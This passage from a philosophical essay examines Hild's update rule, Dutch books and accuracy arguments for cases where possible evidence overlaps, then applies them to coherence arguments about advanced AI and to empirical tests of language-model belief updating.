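The bookmaker makes the cup player the same two offers whichever cup Bonnie lifts, so he can fix both in advance. A naive conditionalizer therefore loses even in the set-up that the non-introspective agent survives.

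Zollman and Dorst conclude that someone ignorant of her own credences will persistently violate Reflection only if her actions are an unreliable guide to those credences. They leave open what would count as a Dutch book against such a person, because if her choices are partly random, even incoherent credences might lose her money only on average rather than for certain.

### Accuracy instead of bets

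Schoenfield arrives at Hild's rule without using bets or citing Hild. She scores credences by how close they are to the truth, giving the top score to credence 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood. She assumes the score is strictly proper, meaning that anyone whose credences obey the probability axioms expects them to score better than any alternative. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace had argued in 2006 that conditionalization has the highest expected accuracy of any update rule, but their proof requires the possible evidence to be true and to form a partition. Schoenfield drops both requirements.

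An update rule assigns a set of credences, U(e), to each proposition e that the agent might learn. An agent who follows the rule adopts U(e) exactly when Te is true. The expected accuracy of the rule is therefore the sum, over every e, of

C(Te) × (the expected accuracy of U(e), given Te).

Each term involves a different U(e), so one can maximize each term separately. Because the score is strictly proper, the agent's conditional credences C(p | Te) have higher expected accuracy given Te than any others, so the best rule is to condition on Te.

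We can measure inaccuracy in the cup game by adding up the squared differences between the player's credence in each cup and the truth, which is 1 for the cup with the ball and 0 for the others. If Bonnie tosses a fair coin whenever she has a choice, naive conditionalization has an expected inaccuracy of 1/2, and Hild's rule has 4/9.

The result is unwelcome to externalists because, if rational update rules are the ones that maximize expected accuracy, anyone who learns e is rationally required to be certain that she learned e. Aaron Bronfman proposed considering only rules that the agent can competently carry out, which might exclude Hild's rule if she can learn something without realizing it. Schoenfield replies that the theory describes ideal information processing. Conditionalization already requires an agent to be certain of everything her evidence entails, and prefixing "I learned that"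 to the proposition she received is likewise just an operation on that proposition. Schoenfield adds that Bronfman's restriction would lead to a messy rule that varies with each agent's abilities, not back to conditionalization.

The best rule to follow can still differ from the best rule to plan on, because plans can go wrong. Suppose the player has the same chance of mistaking which cup Bonnie lifted wherever the ball is. When the player makes this mistake, Hild's rule has an expected inaccuracy of 4/3 and naive conditionalization only 7/6, because Hild's rule makes her more confident than naive conditionalization does in the cup that Bonnie has just shown to be empty. Planning on Hild's rule is better than planning on naive conditionalization if the chance of a mistake is below 1/4, and worse if it is above 1/4.

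However, human fallibility does not rescue naive conditionalization in general. Expected accuracy varies continuously with the chance of error, so a rule that is strictly better when mistakes are impossible is still better when they are rare enough. Therefore, in cases where Hild's rule and naive conditionalization differ, an agent who is confident enough of identifying her evidence correctly will expect to be more accurate if she conditions on having learned e *and* having identified it correctly than if she conditions on e. How confident she has to be depends on the case.

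Like Hild's betting argument, Schoenfield's proof assumes an agent who is certain to respond as planned. Gallow offers a rule for agents who are not. Let Ue be the proposition that she updates as if she had learned e, whether or not she did. Her new credence in p should then be the sum, over every f that she might have learned, of

C(p | Tf) × C(Tf | Ue).

This is an average of the credences that Hild's rule would prescribe for each f, weighted by how likely it is that she really learned f, given that she responds as if she had learned e. If she is certain that she never makes mistakes, all the weight falls on e and the result is Hild's rule. If instead the cup player has a 10% chance of confusing cups 1 and 3, and she updates as if Bonnie had lifted cup 1, her credences should be about 0.07 in cup 1, 0.33 in cup 2 and 0.60 in cup 3. Her credence in cup 2 stays at 1/3, so the bookmaker gets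 nothing. Gallow proves that no plan available to such an agent has higher expected accuracy, for a broad class of strictly proper scores.

Gallow also applies the rule to a simplified version of Williamson's clock, whose hand points to one of four positions. The observer thinks each position equally likely, and expects to respond correctly 80% of the time and to be one position off 10% of the time in each direction. If she updates as if the hand were at 2, the rule gives her credence 0.8 in position 2, 0.1 in each of positions 1 and 3, and 0 in position 4. She is then certain only that the hand is not at 4. Updating as if the hand were at another position would instead make her certain of "not 1", "not 2" or "not 3". These possible certainties overlap, as externalists claim, yet her plan satisfies Reflection.

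## What the argument means for claims that capable agents must be Bayesian

Hild's paper is about rational belief in general, but people who work on AI safety use similar arguments to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They reason that a capable system will avoid needlessly losing things it values, and will therefore look like a Bayesian expected-utility maximizer. Such an agent has credences that obey the probability axioms, conditionalizes on its evidence, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

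### Coherence arguments about advanced AI

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a well-known one in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Yudkowsky imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner pays a penny to swap a slice of mushroom for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, ending up with the original slice and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because keeping the slice would have been strictly better. He presents the example as one of a large family of "coherence theorems" meant to show that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must act as if it had consistent utilities and probabilities.

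The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of the theorems people cite shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The most famous is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Dominated strategies don't appear in it. One of the axioms is Completeness, which requires an agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. Suppose someone must choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still prefers neither, she has a gap in her preferences, which violates Completeness.

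She might then trade the egg for the album, and later pay a dollar to trade back. But she can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Thornley argues that she can follow this policy without ever having to act against her preferences, if she knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead. He concludes that the threat of exploitation gives us little reason to expect advanced AI systems to have complete preferences.

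One could reply that Yudkowsky's argument need not start from those axioms. He also describes a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who cares only about saving lives. If no reallocation of the money would save more lives, the administrator's choices are consistent with a single price per life, except for complications when an option costs more than the remaining budget. Similar reasoning applies if the person with the egg and the album will face such a choice twice, with a dollar added to the egg the second time. If she takes the egg and then the album, she misses a dollar she could have had by taking them in the other order. Thornley's policy prevents this by making her take the egg both times, but then she behaves like someone who values the egg more. Avoiding losses therefore makes her look more like an agent with complete preferences, at least across choices she can foresee and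 plan together.

Hild's result concerns only how credences should change. It has no bearing on preferences, so it does not settle this dispute, and it does not affect the argument that credences at any one time should obey the probability axioms. Even Thornley concedes too much to the other side about updating. He repeats the standard claim that an agent is open to a sure loss if and only if she updates by some rule other than conditionalization, and objects only that this puts no constraint on her preferences. The three-cup game shows that the standard claim can fail when the possible evidence does not form a partition.

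### Two reviews and a seller

An agent whose evidence comes from someone with an interest in the outcome can easily face this problem. Suppose a product has two reviews, each independently favourable with probability 1/2. The seller will show a shopper only one of them. He shows a favourable review if he has one, and tosses a coin to choose between them if both are favourable. The shopper knows all this, and her credence that both reviews are favourable is 1/4.

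If she sees that review 1 is favourable and conditionalizes on this, her credence that both are favourable rises to 1/2, and the same goes for review 2. Both reviews can be favourable, so her possible evidence does not form a partition. An unfavourable review would take her credence to 0. She has a 3/4 chance of seeing a favourable review, so her expected later credence is 3/4 × 1/2, or 3/8. Her current credence is 1/4, so this violates Reflection.

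A bookmaker can turn the difference into a sure loss for her. He buys from her, for $1/4, a ticket that pays $1 if both reviews are favourable. He also sells her, for $3/8, a side bet that pays $1/2 if the review she sees is favourable. If that review is favourable, he sells the ticket back to her for $1/2.

| Review she sees | Ticket sold at 1/4 | Side bet, less its price | Ticket bought back at 1/2 | Shopper's total |
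|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | +1/4 | +1/8 | −1/2 | −1/8 |
| Unfavourable | +1/4 | −3/8 | no trade | −1/8 |

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much an agent can lose to this kind of exploitation if she must be able to cover her bets. A bookmaker can take at most D/(1 + D) of her wealth for certain, where D is the distance between her current credences and her expected later ones. Here D is 1/8, so her guaranteed loss could be as much as a ninth of her wealth.

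Under Hild's rule, the shopper instead conditions on which review the seller showed her. The probability that both reviews are favourable and the seller shows review 1 is 1/4 × 1/2, or 1/8. The probability that only review 1 is favourable, in which case he has to show it, is 1/4. When she sees a favourable review 1, her credence that both are favourable should therefore be 1/8 divided by 3/8, or 1/3. Her expected later credence is 3/4 × 1/3, which is again 1/4, so the bookmaker no longer profits.

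If the seller had picked a review blindly, the shopper would have been right to update to 1/2 on seeing a favourable one. The naive shopper thus updates as if the choice were blind, but bets on which kind of review she will see as if it were not. She loses money because of this inconsistency. Someone who sincerely believed that the seller chose blindly would be wrong about the seller but still coherent. She would pay only $1/4 for the side bet and would face no sure loss.

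### How much "Bayesian" still predicts

The alignment researcher Abram Demski has written about how hard it is to reason about filtered evidence. He also discusses, in his post *Radical Probabilism*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's view that an agent can rationally change its credences without becoming certain of any proposition. Huttegger gives Jeffrey's example of someone looking at furniture in a dimly lit room. She becomes more confident about its color but not certain, and she may be unable to state exactly what she has learned.

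Many such changes can be represented as conditioning in a richer set of possibilities, although they seem to depart even further from conditionalization than Hild's rule does. This result is called superconditioning. In 1982 Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell asked when a change from one set of credences to another can be represented this way. If the original possibilities are finite in number, the only requirement is that nothing goes from zero credence to positive credence. When the agent might later have any of several sets of credences, the general form of Reflection in Huttegger's theorem requires the agent's current credences to be a weighted average of those sets.

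The construction splits each original possibility into copies, one for each set of credences the agent might adopt, and labels each copy with its set. Each copy's probability is the weight of that set multiplied by the credence the set gives to the original possibility. Conditioning on a label then produces exactly the credences in that set. For an agent who follows Hild's rule, the labels can be the propositions about what she has learned, weighted by her credences in them. She is therefore a Bayesian in this wider sense, even though she isn't a naive conditionalizer.

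This is the main limit on using Hild's argument against the claim about capable agents. Anyone who meant only that such agents will behave as if conditioning on *something* can accept his whole argument. But this version of the claim is much weaker, and it is true even of the naive shopper if we can freely choose the weights on her possible later credences. She might see either review, and it might be favourable or unfavourable. If we give each of these four cases a weight of 1/4, her possible later credences average out to her current ones. Those weights would be right if the seller chose blindly, but the actual probabilities are 3/8 for each favourable review and, if he tosses a coin when both are unfavourable, 1/8 for each unfavourable one.

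*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) contains a similar result. A decision maker who averages the evidence that advocates choose to disclose acts exactly like a Bayesian who believes that the choice of what to disclose is unrelated to the evidence or the truth. Huttegger accordingly treats the existence of a superconditioning model as at most a necessary condition for rational learning. The propositions in the model may be mathematical artifacts that correspond to nothing the agent could have learned.

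The weaker claim also lets us predict less about behaviour. Under naive conditionalization, we can predict that the shopper's credence that both reviews are favourable will move to 1/2 if we know her initial credences and which favourable review she saw. Under Hild's rule, we also need to know what she believes about the seller. If she thinks he shows a bad review whenever he has one, a favourable review should make her certain that both are favourable. If she thinks he always shows review 2 when both are favourable, seeing a favourable review 1 should make her certain that review 2 is bad. Depending on her beliefs about the seller, the same review can coherently take her to any credence from 0 to 1.

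Katja Grace discusses a parallel problem about utilities in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. A traveller who pays an airline to fly out and pays again to fly home has spent money to end up where they started, but if they wanted the trip, nobody has exploited them. If an agent can care about whole histories, then any sequence of behaviour is consistent with maximizing expected utility. Grace still thinks coherence arguments imply some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. But to predict what a coherent AI system will do, one needs to know independently what it values and, if Hild is right, how it thinks it gets its evidence.

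### Tests on language models

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested the coherence of 15 models' credences at a single time by asking for the probabilities of logically related events in the stock market. A bettor could guarantee a profit of about 0.2% of the amount staked against the most coherent model and about 20% against the least coherent. More coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This gives some support to the part of the claim that Hild does not dispute, which is that capable agents have coherent credences at any one time.

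Other studies test whether credences form a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value always equals the current one. This tests Reflection, not naive conditionalization. A test of naive conditionalization has to specify the evidence e and compare the new credence with the old conditional credence C(p | e), much as *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares observed updates with expected ones. The two tests can give opposite results. The naive shopper passes the conditionalization test but fails the martingale test, because her average credence rises from 1/4 to 3/8. A shopper who follows Hild's rule passes the martingale test but fails the conditionalization test.

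In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with their earlier answers in view. A model's own answers give it no new information about the world, so the probability of each option should not drift in a predictable direction. In the example they plot for Llama, the average probabilities shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five answers that the model had given independently reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the models to match their early predictions to their later ones. The test is close to Reflection as philosophers state it, because it averages over the answers that the model itself predicts it will give. But Kim and colleagues point out that stable averages are necessary, not sufficient, for a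 martingale.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looked instead at how the credences of six larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, change during reasoning. The models were given forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. A separate model rated the credence expressed at each step of the reasoning. The score measures how well the starting credence predicts the change. A score of 0.1 means that if a model's starting credence is 0.5 higher on one question than on another, its credence will on average rise by 0.05 more per step of reasoning.

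When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject, meaning that the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The mean score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, no score differed significantly from zero.

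These scores are weaker evidence about Reflection than they may seem, because they average over a set of questions rather than over the model's own expectations. Suppose a model starts out too cautious, giving 0.7 to events that happen 80% of the time and 0.3 to events that happen 20% of the time. If good reasoning corrects this, the score will be positive even though the model has become more accurate. But He and colleagues found that scores further from zero went with less accurate forecasts, which suggests that harmless correction does not fully explain the scores.

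Models do much better on a direct test of Bayes' rule when they can reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models invented protein classes, the exact probabilities of each experimental result, and up to six results to learn from. The models' credences soon diverged from the correct ones when they answered without reasoning, but recent open models that reasoned first came close to the exact answer in the simpler version of the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro also came close in a harder version that requires simulation, once it could run code. However, the possible results of each experiment exclude one another, so naive conditionalization and Hild's rule agree on this test. Success therefore does not show which rule a model would follow when someone else selects its evidence.

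Greater accuracy also doesn't always bring greater coherence over time. Reason and colleagues compared statistical and machine-learning methods on eight datasets. TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, was the most accurate on seven of them. But on all five classification datasets, it departed from the martingale condition at least ten times as much as a nearly coherent method that was generally less accurate.
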